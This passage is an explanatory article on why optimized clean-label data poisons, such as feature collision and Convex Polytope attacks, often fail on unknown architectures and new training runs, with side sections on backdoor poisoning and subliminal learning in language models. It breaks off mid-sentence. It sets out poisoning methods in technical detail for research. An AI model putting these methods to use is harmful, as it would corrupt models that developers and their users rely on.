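# Why optimized data poisons often fail on unknown architectures and new training runs

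## What is an optimized poison, and what must it survive?

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model through its training data, without touching the finished model. Developers of image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, often gather their training images from the web. An attacker may therefore only need to post altered pictures and wait for a collection program to copy them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gave an early description of this route.

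In *MetaPoison* (2020), for example, Huang, Geiping and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a particular photograph of a bird as a dog, without altering that photograph or including it in the training set. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They slightly changed 500 of the dog photographs, 1% of the training set, by shifting pixel values by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale and applying a small remapping of colors. The pictures still showed dogs and kept the label "dog". The researchers then trained new networks on the whole training set, including the altered dogs. They did this for ten bird photographs, with a new set of altered dogs for each bird and six networks per set. A majority of the 60 networks labeled the target bird a dog, and accuracy on other images hardly changed.

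Each altered dog photograph is a poison, and the original photograph is its base image. The bird is the target. These poisons are clean-label, because a person checking them would agree with their labels. Without that restriction the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could add the bird image to the training set under the label "dog", but a human reviewer could easily spot it. The poison budget is the number or share of training images that the attacker may alter, and the perturbation bound, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel.

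The poisons are "optimized" because a computation chooses the pixel changes. The attacker runs this computation on their own network, called the surrogate. Someone else then trains the victim, the model under attack. Poison transfer is success on a victim that differs from the surrogate. A trial counts as a success only if the victim gives the target the label the attacker chose, so misclassifying a bird as a frog is a failure if the attacker chose a different label.

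*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a system that screens luggage images. The attacker wants one bag to pass as safe. The operator trains on secretly poisoned data, finds normal accuracy on the validation images and deploys the system, which appears to work until it classifies that bag as safe.

Two related attacks have different aims. A triggered backdoor makes the model misclassify any image that carries a certain mark, so the attacker must alter the test image as well as the training data. An availability attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy, which ordinary validation can reveal.

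### How the victim trains and what the attacker knows

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each governed by adjustable numbers called weights. These layers turn the image into a vector of features, which a final linear classifier uses to assign a class. The space of such vectors is called the feature space. How much of the network the victim retrains matters a lot to the attacker.

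In linear fine-tuning, the victim freezes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains only a new linear classifier on top. An attacker who has the same network knows exactly where the target and every poison will lie in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of this kind that separated dogs from fish, and a single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials. The setting favored the attacker because a classifier with 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images was almost certain to fit the poison.

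End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from a pre-trained network, but the victim keeps training every layer. The feature space therefore shifts during training, partly in response to the poisons. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

Training from scratch starts all weights at random values, so the attacker has no existing feature space to work from. According to Huang and colleagues, no clean-label attack had succeeded against a model trained this way before theirs.

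Papers use different names for these settings. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) calls the first two linear and end-to-end transfer learning. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, use "end-to-end training" to mean further training of a pre-trained network. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, give the clearest division, sorting earlier experiments by whether they use a frozen feature extractor, end-to-end fine-tuning or from-scratch training.

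Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim network. A white-box attacker knows its weights, a grey-box attacker knows only its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and a black-box attacker knows neither. The white-box setting applies only to pre-trained networks, because the weights must exist when the attacker computes the poisons. If the victim will be trained from scratch, the attacker can know at most its architecture.

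Papers also use these terms loosely, which affects how their results should be read. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its attacker "white-box" because the attacker knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme, although the victims trained from scratch start from random weights. Geiping and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture but nothing about the training procedure. Both are grey-box by the definitions above, but Xu and colleagues' attacker knows much more. In a version revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that use surrogates to target unknown architectures, on the ground that these suffer "a severe performance drop".

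An older scheme, from *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), is more detailed than the white, grey and black labels, which don't specify what the attacker knows about the data. It lists four things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. It also distinguishes an attacker who lacks the data and collects a substitute from one who lacks the algorithm and trains a substitute model.

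### The bilevel problem

Suppose for now that the attacker knows how the victim will train. Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's task, for one target, as

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

$F(x,\theta)$ is the network's output for image $x$ when its weights are $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far that output is from a given label. The training set has $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the change the attacker makes to image $i$. The set $\mathcal C$ contains the permitted changes, which are at most ε in size at every pixel and zero for images outside the poison budget. The right-hand side is ordinary training on the poisoned data. The left-hand side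 is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained network gives the target $x^t$ the attacker's chosen label $y^{\text{adv}}$.

The problem is bilevel because one minimization sits inside another. The poisons do not appear in the attacker's loss directly; they affect it only through the weights that training produces. To improve a poison, the attacker has to work out how a small change to a pixel would alter those final weights. If training always ended at a single, well-behaved minimum, calculus would supply the answer:

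$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\Delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\Delta},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. Early attacks on support vector machines and regression models relied on this method, but Muñoz-González and colleagues note that its complexity ruled out neural networks. A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries.

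Size is only part of the problem. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, point out that when a network has more weights than it needs to fit its data, $H$ has no inverse and the derivative is not unique. Many weight settings then fit the training set equally well, and in a poisoning attack some may classify the bird as a dog while others classify it as a bird. The formula does not determine which one the victim will reach, since that depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. Even with unlimited computing power, the attacker would have to assume something about the victim's training run before the problem had a definite answer.

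The training loss of a deep network is also nonconvex. It has many valleys, and no practical method is guaranteed to find the lowest. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) observes that accepting a local minimum leaves open which local minimum should count. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that bilevel problems built only from polynomials are, in the worst case, one level above the class NP in difficulty, and that the outer objective can jump as the outer variable changes. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) shows that for some problems whose inner loss is convex but lacks a sharply curved bowl shape, a standard class of algorithms cannot efficiently find even a point where the outer slope is zero. These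 worst-case theorems rule out a general method with guarantees, but they do not show that any particular set of dog photographs is hard to poison.

One can also skip the formula and differentiate through the training run itself, step by step. For years this required too many computing resources for deep networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made it much more practical with an algorithm that stores a few checkpoints and replays the training between them. The algorithm computes exact gradients through thousands of training steps in models with billions of weights. Replay works only if every random choice in the run stays fixed, so each gradient applies only to that run. With standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally useless, so the researchers had to redesign the network and its training to get usable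 ones.

They then attacked overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images, using a new random initialization and data order for each update of the poisons. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under the redesigned training, and from 92.8% to 82.6% when the same poisons were used in ordinary training. Most of the damage carried over, but these poisons were not restricted to small pixel changes or fixed correct labels, so they are a poor guide to clean-label attacks on a single target.

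Most attacks on deep networks use approximations that take less computation. Feature collision moves a poison close to the target in the feature space of a fixed network. Unrolled training differentiates through a few training steps instead of the whole run. Gradient matching adjusts the poisons so that they push the weights in the same direction as a mislabeled copy of the target would.

### The objective for an unknown victim

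A perfect solution of the bilevel problem for one network would still not be what the attacker needs. Huang and colleagues found that poisons computed on a single surrogate overfit to its weights at that moment in training, and failed to steer newly initialized networks. They proposed to view the true objective as an average over random starts and over the random paths that training can take. Extending the average to everything else that the attacker may not know gives

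$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_{v\sim\mathcal V}\Big[\mathcal L\big(F_v(x^t,\theta_v(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big],\qquad v=(\text{architecture, initialization, batch order, augmentation, optimizer, schedule}).$$

Each $v$ is one complete way of training a victim, $\mathcal V$ is the distribution of victims the attacker might face, and $\theta_v(\Delta)$ is the set of weights at which that training run stops. Defining $\theta_v(\Delta)$ this way removes the ambiguity over minima, because a fully specified run ends at one set of weights, but the attacker must now do well across many such runs.

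The table lists the six sources of variation and what each level of knowledge leaves open.

| Source of variation | What it covers | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Number, type and arrangement of layers | known | known | open |
| Initialization | Weights at which training begins | known for the pre-trained layers | open | open |
| Batch order | Which images enter each small update, and when | open | open | open |
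| Augmentation | Random crops, flips and shifts of training images | open | open | open |
| Optimizer | Rule for updating weights, with its learning rate, batch size and regularization | open | open | open |
| Schedule | Length of training and changes in the learning rate | open | open | open |

The labels determine only the first two rows. The others depend on each study's assumptions. For example, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, learning rate and optimizer but cannot influence initialization or batch sampling. Knowledge of the victim's clean images could be a seventh row. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know these images, while Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can at least collect a similar set.

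An open row does not always matter much. In linear fine-tuning with a known network, only the last layer starts from random weights. Training a linear classifier on fixed features is a convex problem, so different runs tend to reach nearly the same solution. Xu and colleagues therefore ran one trial per attack in this setting, but used eight random initializations per attack when training from scratch.

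No attacker can compute the expectation, since nobody has a list of all possible victims. An attacker can instead average the loss over a sample of surrogates and hope that the average holds for other networks. This is the ordinary problem of generalization in machine learning, with networks in place of data points. Poisons can fit the surrogates closely and still have no effect on a network outside the sample.

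Expected loss is also only a stand-in for the success rate. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the attacker's label. Suppose that label is "dog", and one set of poisons leads every victim to give "dog" a probability of 0.41 and "bird" 0.5. The average loss is about 0.89, and the attack never succeeds. Another set leads nine victims in ten to give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth to give it 0.0001. Its average loss is slightly worse, about 0.93, but it succeeds nine times in ten.

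### The difference from an adversarial example

Much of what researchers know about attacks on unknown networks comes from adversarial examples, test images with small changes that make a finished model misclassify them. There the attacker solves a single minimization,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x^t+\delta,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),$$

in which the change $\delta$ goes onto the target itself and the weights $\theta$ stay where they are. The attacker may not know $\theta$, but it exists. If the model answers queries, the attacker can send it images, train a substitute that imitates its answers, and compute the change on the substitute.

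Zhu and colleagues describe the boundary between classes in such a model as "unknown but fixed", and argue that a poisoning victim's boundary is harder to predict. The attacker computes the poisons before the victim exists, and so cannot query it. The victim also adjusts to the poisons during training, whereas a finished model does not adjust to an adversarial example. Training pushes the network to classify each altered dog as a dog, and a flexible network may learn to do so while still classifying the bird as a bird.

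## Why does a poison fitted to one network fail on another?

Feature collision is the simplest of the approximations to the bilevel problem, and it shows most plainly how a poison comes to depend on one network. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $b$ and a target $t$, and compute the poison

$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ turns an image into its feature vector. The first term pulls the poison toward the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates a gradient step that shrinks the feature distance with a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to the base. It includes no training at all, so the attacker relies on a guess about how the victim will respond to the finished poison.

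The guess is a good one in linear fine-tuning. The poison lies next to the target in feature space but carries the label of the base class, so the new linear classifier has to tilt its boundary to put the poison on the base-class side, and the target ends up there too. In the dog-and-fish experiment, where every attack succeeded, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. The victims gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. If the poison and target have identical features, a linear classifier must give them the same label.

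The guess fails when the victim retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues made a poisoned frog image whose features closely matched those of a target airplane image in a small CIFAR-10 network, then continued training the network on data that included the poison. The earlier layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of the frogs, while the target's features stayed among those of the airplanes. The decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Ten passes through the data separated the poison from the target, even though the surrogate and the victim had started with identical weights.

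The attack with 50 overlaid poisons used a different base image for each poison and blended the target into it at 30% opacity. It succeeded about 60% of the time when the goal was to make the victim network classify a bird as a dog. When the goal was to make the network classify airplanes as frogs, the attack succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the airplanes that the clean network classified with least confidence. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when any one of the overlay, the variety of base images or the collision step was left out.

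Unlike the collision, the overlay puts part of the target's actual picture into the poison, where any network can detect it. It also changes the poison image far more visibly. At 30% opacity, a pixel can shift by as much as 76 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the limit of 8 in the *MetaPoison* experiments.

### A collision in two dimensions

A toy example with two-pixel images shows why two images that collide in one feature space may not collide in another. The surrogate computes the single feature $x_1+x_2$, and the victim computes $x_1-x_2$. Both features separate the target from the base image by 2, so comparing the networks' accuracy on clean images would not reveal that they differ.

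| Image | Pixels | Surrogate's feature | Victim's feature | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | – |
| Base image | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison fitted to the surrogate | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best compromise with the same largest change | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison fitted to both networks | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Moving the base image to (1, 1) produces an exact collision in the surrogate but leaves the victim's gap at 2. The victim maps this poison and the unaltered base image to the same feature value, so training on the poison gives no reason to move the boundary. A collision in both networks requires $x_1+x_2=2$ and $x_1-x_2=2$, which only the target itself, (2, 0), satisfies. Moving the base image there doubles the largest pixel change.

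Something similar happens with real images. Zhu and colleagues tried to alter pictures of hooks so that their feature vectors matched that of a fish picture in many surrogates at once. Each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of conditions, one for every entry in its feature vector. Optimizing for all of them made the hook pictures look more like the fish, and one gained a visible tail.

The toy collision fails because the surrogate discards $x_1-x_2$, the one quantity that the victim keeps. Image networks also discard much of their input. The small network in the frog experiment reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to fewer than 200 features. Many different pictures must therefore share nearly the same features, and feature collision searches for one that matches the target's features but still looks like the base image. A network that discards different information can give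 that picture and the target different features.

Networks can also differ in ways that leave a collision intact. If the victim's features were only a rotation of the surrogate's, two images with identical features in one network would have identical features in the other. This limits how far a recent explanation of failed transfer applies to poisons. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function through different internal features. It proves that a change to the pixels harms both equally, while a change added directly to the feature vector usually does not carry over. Under a random rotation of $H$ features, the average size of the effect that carries over is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, or 3.5% for 512 features, and the effect is as likely to reverse direction as to keep it.

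They also trained ten copies of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, differing only in random seed. Pixel changes computed on some copies fooled the others almost as often as the copies they were computed on. Changes inserted into the internal layers mostly had no effect on other copies and partly worked only at the first layer. So networks that differ only in seed don't have interchangeable internal vectors. But these attacks targeted models that were already trained, and the internal ones didn't change pixels at all. A feature collision falls somewhere between the two cases, because it changes pixels to reach a goal defined by one network's features.

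*VEAttack* (2025) offers a related explanation for large image encoders, the parts of vision-language models that process pictures. Attacks computed on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL rarely worked on other models, and a plot showed each encoder's features in a separate cluster. The separate clusters are weak evidence on their own, because shifting or rotating the features would also produce them without breaking a collision.

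### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by degree, whereas the toy example treats it as all or nothing. They study availability attacks and define a poison's transferability as the victim's loss $L$ on clean validation data after training with the poison.

Let $g_v$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the poison's pixels, and $g_s$ the same gradient on the surrogate. Both include the effect of a pixel change on the trained weights, so each requires the derivative with the inverse Hessian from the bilevel problem. If the attacker makes a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by about $\delta^\top g_v$. An attacker who sees only the surrogate, and may make a change of Euclidean length at most $r$, will choose $\delta=r\,g_s/\|g_s\|$. Substituting gives

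$$\Delta L\ \approx\ r\,\frac{g_s^\top g_v}{\|g_s\|}\ =\ r\,\|g_v\|\cos\theta\ \le\ r\,\|g_v\|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve.

In the formula, the size of the victim's input gradient, $\|g_v\|$, measures how vulnerable the victim is to any attack of this kind. The alignment, $\cos\theta$, is the share of the white-box effect that remains when the model changes. In the toy example, the gradients of the two features are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the alignment is zero. Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity that is not in the bound, the variance of the surrogate's loss when it is retrained on fresh samples of data. They reason that a surrogate with an irregular loss surface may lead the attacker to a local optimum that disappears in any other model.

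The formula holds exactly only when the loss is linear in the pixels. Optimizing a poison against a deep network takes many steps across a curved loss surface, and two gradients that point the same way at the base image may soon diverge. An attacker also cannot measure the alignment without access to the victim network, so it is easier to use alignment to explain a failure afterwards than to predict one.

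Demontis and colleagues tested poisons on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 8 from 9. Their surrogates were linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with a curved boundary (an RBF kernel), logistic regression and ridge classifiers. They trained each with weak and with strong regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. The victims also included random forests and neural networks. The digit models trained on 500 clean images, and at the highest dose poisons made up 20% of the training set. The table gives test error at that dose, averaged over ten splits of the data.

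| Victim on the digit task | Error without poisons | Poisons from strongly regularized logistic regression | Poisons from weakly regularized linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weakly regularized | 4% | 40% | 29% |
| Logistic regression, weakly regularized | 4% | 37% | 19% |
| Ridge classifier, weakly regularized | 5% | 33% | 14% |
| RBF SVM, weakly regularized | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Fully connected network, unregularized | 4% | 5% | 12% |
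| Convolutional network | 4% | 3% | 11% |

Poisons from the logistic surrogate did great damage to other linear models and none to the convolutional network. They raised the weakly regularized SVM's error above the 34% reached by a white-box attack, apparently because the smoother surrogate led the search to a better optimum. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the neural networks resisted because a flexible model can fit odd-looking poisons without changing how it classifies anything else. On the faces, though, poisons from the same kind of surrogate raised the convolutional network's error from 26% to 36% and the fully connected networks' error from 16–17% to 33%. These networks were trained on only 300 images.

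The three quantities were not equally good predictors. Vulnerability varied with regularization as expected. A white-box attack at the 20% dose raised the error of the weakly regularized linear SVM to 34%, but that of the strongly regularized one only to 9%. Alignment had a correlation of 0.31 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error on both datasets, compared with 0.91 for adversarial examples on the digits. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation, so alignment explains only a small part of the measured differences between poisons. Low variance in the surrogate helped adversarial examples transfer but mattered less for poisons, and among the SVMs the surrogates with higher variance did better. The best surrogates generally had about as much regularization as the victim.

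These results apply only partly to deep networks. As in linear fine-tuning, training has essentially one solution, so random seeds do not matter. The models work on fixed inputs, so no feature space can shift during training. The experiments used neural networks only as victims, because Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability attacks on them an open problem. The attacker also aimed to raise overall error rather than to have one image given a chosen label. The same algebra would apply to a targeted attack, with the attacker's loss on the target in place of $L$, but these experiments do not show how well it would predict success there.

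### Overfitting to the surrogates

Huang and colleagues' finding that poisons overfit to a single surrogate suggests a broader explanation, in which surrogates act as training data and victims as test data. The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let $J(\Delta)$ be the attacker's loss averaged over all possible victims, and $\hat J(\Delta)$ the average over the surrogates. The attacker finds the poisons $\hat\Delta$ that minimize $\hat J$, but would prefer the poisons $\Delta^*$ that minimize $J$. The price of using surrogates is

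$$J(\hat\Delta)-J(\Delta^*)=\big[J(\hat\Delta)-\hat J(\hat\Delta)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\Delta)-\hat J(\Delta^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\Delta^*)-J(\Delta^*)\big]\ \le\ 2\sup_\Delta|J(\Delta)-\hat J(\Delta)|.$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\Delta$ minimizes the surrogate average. Each of the other brackets is at most the largest gap between the two averages. Yao, Zhang and colleagues prove this inequality for adversarial examples in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024). The proof needs only that the attacker has minimized the surrogate average, so it holds for poisons too.

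Their further results, which bound the size of the gap itself, are harder to apply to poisoning. They assume that the surrogates are already trained and come from the same distribution as the models under attack. But a poison changes the weights of every network that trains on it, and a victim with an unfamiliar architecture may come from outside the attacker's distribution. The usual remedy is to add surrogates, which in that case helps only if they resemble the victim in ways that affect whether the poison transfers.

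Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from image poisoning. They used feature collision to compute poisons on 18 surrogate networks, three from each of six architectures, and tested them in linear fine-tuning. The victims included newly trained networks of those six architectures and of two others. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight architectures. It had difficulty even on the original six, where the victims differed from the surrogates only in random seed and in the use of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons.

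However, a low success rate alone does not prove overfitting, which means that the attack does well on the surrogates and badly on the victim. With 18 networks to fit, the poisons may not have collided with the target even in the surrogates, just as the compromise at (1, 0) in the toy example leaves a gap of 1 in both networks. Zhu and colleagues plotted both losses for one target and found that turning on dropout while computing the poisons lowered the loss on the victims. Dropout makes each step use a slightly different network, so this is what one would expect if the poisons had been overfitting, but it is only one example.

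Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, report the same pattern in recommender systems, where the poisons are fake user profiles that promote chosen items. They call it overfitting to the surrogate. An existing attack raised the rate at which five films appeared in users' top-ten lists by 32% on the surrogate, but by only 16%, 18% and 22% on three other models. Some of those models may also be harder to poison, which in Demontis and colleagues' terms would mean smaller gradients, not poor alignment with the surrogate's. A white-box attack on each model would distinguish this from overfitting.

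### When the victim learns the difference

A rival explanation is that a capable network may resist a poison because it learns to tell the poison from the target, and the choice of surrogate may have little to do with it. The clearest case is Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, where the poisoned frog returned to the other frogs during training. The attacker had the victim's exact starting weights, so there was no mismatch between networks when training began.

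If overfitting explains the failures, victims that resemble the surrogates should be the easiest to poison. If poisons fail because the victim learns the difference, stronger networks should resist better, whether or not the attacker had a similar surrogate.

Zhu and colleagues' end-to-end experiments provide a rough test of whether poisons fail because they overfit the surrogate networks. They used twelve surrogates from four architectures and a method that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space instead of placing each one on top of it. When they applied the method only to the final features, almost every attack failed. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, which was among the surrogate architectures, and highest on ResNet18, a smaller relative that was not. If overfitting were the only cause, the attack should have worked better on ResNet50. Zhu and colleagues suggest that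 the larger network generalizes better and so learns to separate the poisons from the target.

Mismatch still mattered when the attack applied the same objective to several layers at once. Success rose above 60% on all four surrogate architectures but remained very low on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from theirs. A difference in learning cannot easily explain why ResNet50 went from complete resistance to frequent failure while GoogLeNet continued to resist.

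In linear fine-tuning, greater capacity offered no such protection, because a frozen network cannot rearrange its features to separate a poison from the target. When the surrogates and victims had trained on entirely different images, the poisons worked better on two high-capacity networks, DPN92 and DenseNet121, than on the smaller SENet18 and MobileNetV2.

How well each explanation applies depends on how the victim network is trained. When its features are frozen, the poison fails because the two networks' feature spaces differ, which overfitting describes well. With end-to-end training, the victim can undo even a perfectly matched collision, and an unfamiliar architecture makes the attack harder still. Relearning defeats the poison partly because the feature-collision objective measures distances in a fixed network, so it does not penalize a poison that the next few training steps will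 neutralize.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the more recent evidence comes from related problems. It bears on whether data affects different networks in different ways, or whether heavy optimization makes a poison unusually specific.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) supports the second possibility. It compares language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same varied collections of text. When changing the collection lowered the small model's loss on a test, it usually lowered the large model's loss too, though the strength of the correlation depended on the test and the small model's size. So ordinary differences in data have broadly similar effects on quite different networks. An optimized poison differs from these ordinary changes because its maker selected it from a vast number of possible images for its effect on particular weights.

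Over-optimization can make an attack fail even when the network stays the same. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in language models, where the attacker chooses which training examples will carry a trigger phrase. Success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the examples chosen, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisons held fixed. A common shortcut is to estimate each example's influence separately and take the highest scorers. Optimizing such a score too aggressively could reduce success, because the estimates are imprecise and ignore how poisons reinforce or duplicate one another. A predictor trained on the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs raised success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best of these shortcuts, and one trained on small runs remained useful for full-scale ones. These poisons were selected text examples,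 not altered images, but part of the loss in feature collision can also come from optimizing a poor substitute for training, before any change of architecture.

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest how much the network itself can matter. In these experiments, a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's output and picks up one of the teacher's preferences, even though the output seems unrelated to that preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been instructed to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. The student built on Llama, a different model family, did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting used a single random seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same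 gap.

A shared starting point does not seem essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences still passed between Pythia language models when the researchers changed the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both. They also passed between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot share initial weights because their layers differ in number and width. Nobody had optimized these number sequences against a surrogate, so they are only a loose parallel to poisons. Still, they show that one dataset can affect one network strongly and another faintly but measurably. The toy example, with its perpendicular features, leaves out this difference of degree.

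## Does surrounding the target with poisons improve transfer?

Feature collision works only if each poison nearly matches the target's whole feature vector. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues proposed Convex Polytope, an attack with a looser goal. It makes several poisons for one target, and the poisons can all be some distance from the target as long as it lies between them in feature space.

The attack tries to place the target "between" the poisons, meaning inside their convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations, which are weighted averages whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The hull is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three.

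### The guarantee and its two conditions

With $k$ poisons and $m$ surrogates, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{c_{ij}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{ij}\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j}c_{ij}=1,\ \ \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $f_i$ gives the features of surrogate $i$, $p_j$ is the poison made from base image $b_j$, and $c_{ij}$ is that poison's weight in surrogate $i$. The numerator is the squared distance from the target $t$ to a point in the hull. The denominator keeps a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. The weights can differ between surrogates, so the target may be near one corner of the hull in one network and near the middle in another.

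The hull matters because any linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must give the same label to a target inside the hull. If the target lies outside, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

For the proof, suppose the poisons are ships and the target is a frog, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and write $z_j$ and $z_t$ for their feature vectors. A linear classifier chooses between the two classes by the sign of a score $s(z)=w^\top z+a$, where a positive score means "ship". If $z_t=\sum_j c_jz_j$, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, then $s(z_t)=\sum_j c_j\,s(z_j)$, so the target's score is a weighted average of the poisons' scores. If the classifier labels every poison "ship", those scores are all positive, so it labels the target "ship" too. With ten classes, the same argument applies to "ship" against each of the other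 nine.

For the second half, let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to a target outside it, and let $d=u-z_t$. Every poison satisfies $d^\top(z_j-u)\ge 0$, because otherwise a small step from $u$ toward that poison would end closer to the target. The classifier $s(z)=d^\top\big(z-\tfrac12(u+z_t)\big)$ then gives every poison a score of at least $\tfrac12\|d\|^2$ and the target a score of $-\tfrac12\|d\|^2$. Training may not find this classifier, so an attack can succeed even when the target is outside the hull.

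A near miss can be good enough. If the target is a distance $\rho$ from the hull and the lowest score of any poison is $s_{\min}>0$, then

$$s(z_t)\ \ge\ s_{\min}-\|w\|\,\rho .$$

The target is still classified as a ship if $\rho$ is less than $s_{\min}/\|w\|$, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest poison.

The attack is therefore guaranteed to work if the victim fits the poisons, labeling them all as ships, and the target lies in or near their hull in the victim's own feature space. Zhu and colleagues argue that the first condition usually holds because developers tend to train until a model fits its training data. The attacker relies on the surrogates to meet the second. Feature collision requires the target to be near a single poison. The region near a hull is larger, so Zhu and colleagues expected the hull attack to tolerate more difference between networks.

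Their algorithm alternates between optimizing the weights and the pixels. With the poisons fixed, it finds the best weights in each surrogate by taking gradient steps and projecting the result back onto the permitted weights. It then fixes the weights, takes one gradient step on the pixels and clips any change larger than ε, repeating the cycle up to 4,000 times. *Bullseye Polytope* reports that with 18 surrogates, the algorithm took about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisons, and about 15 of those hours went to the weights. Zhu and colleagues had expected the weights to take little computation, since each network has only five of them.

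### Moving the target to the center

The Convex Polytope loss reaches zero once the target is on the edge of the poisons' convex hull, so minimizing it does not bring the target any deeper inside. Suppose three poisons have features (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The loss is zero for a target at (1.5, 0), which lies on an edge of the triangle with weights of ½, ½ and 0, and also for a target at (1, 1), which lies at the center with weights of ⅓ each.

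If the poisons keep these positions in the victim but each target lands 0.3 lower, the first target moves to (1.5, −0.3), outside the triangle, and a horizontal line at height −0.15 separates it from all three poisons. The second moves to (1, 0.7) and stays inside, so any linear classifier that fits the poisons must mislabel it. This target could move about 0.7 in any direction before leaving the triangle.

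The example also shows that surrounding the target can matter more than being close to it. The target at (1, 1) is 1.4 away from its nearest poison. Two poisons at (0.9, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.2) would each be only 0.22 away, but a horizontal line at height 1.1 would separate them from the target.

The Bullseye Polytope attack fixes every weight at $1/k$ and solves

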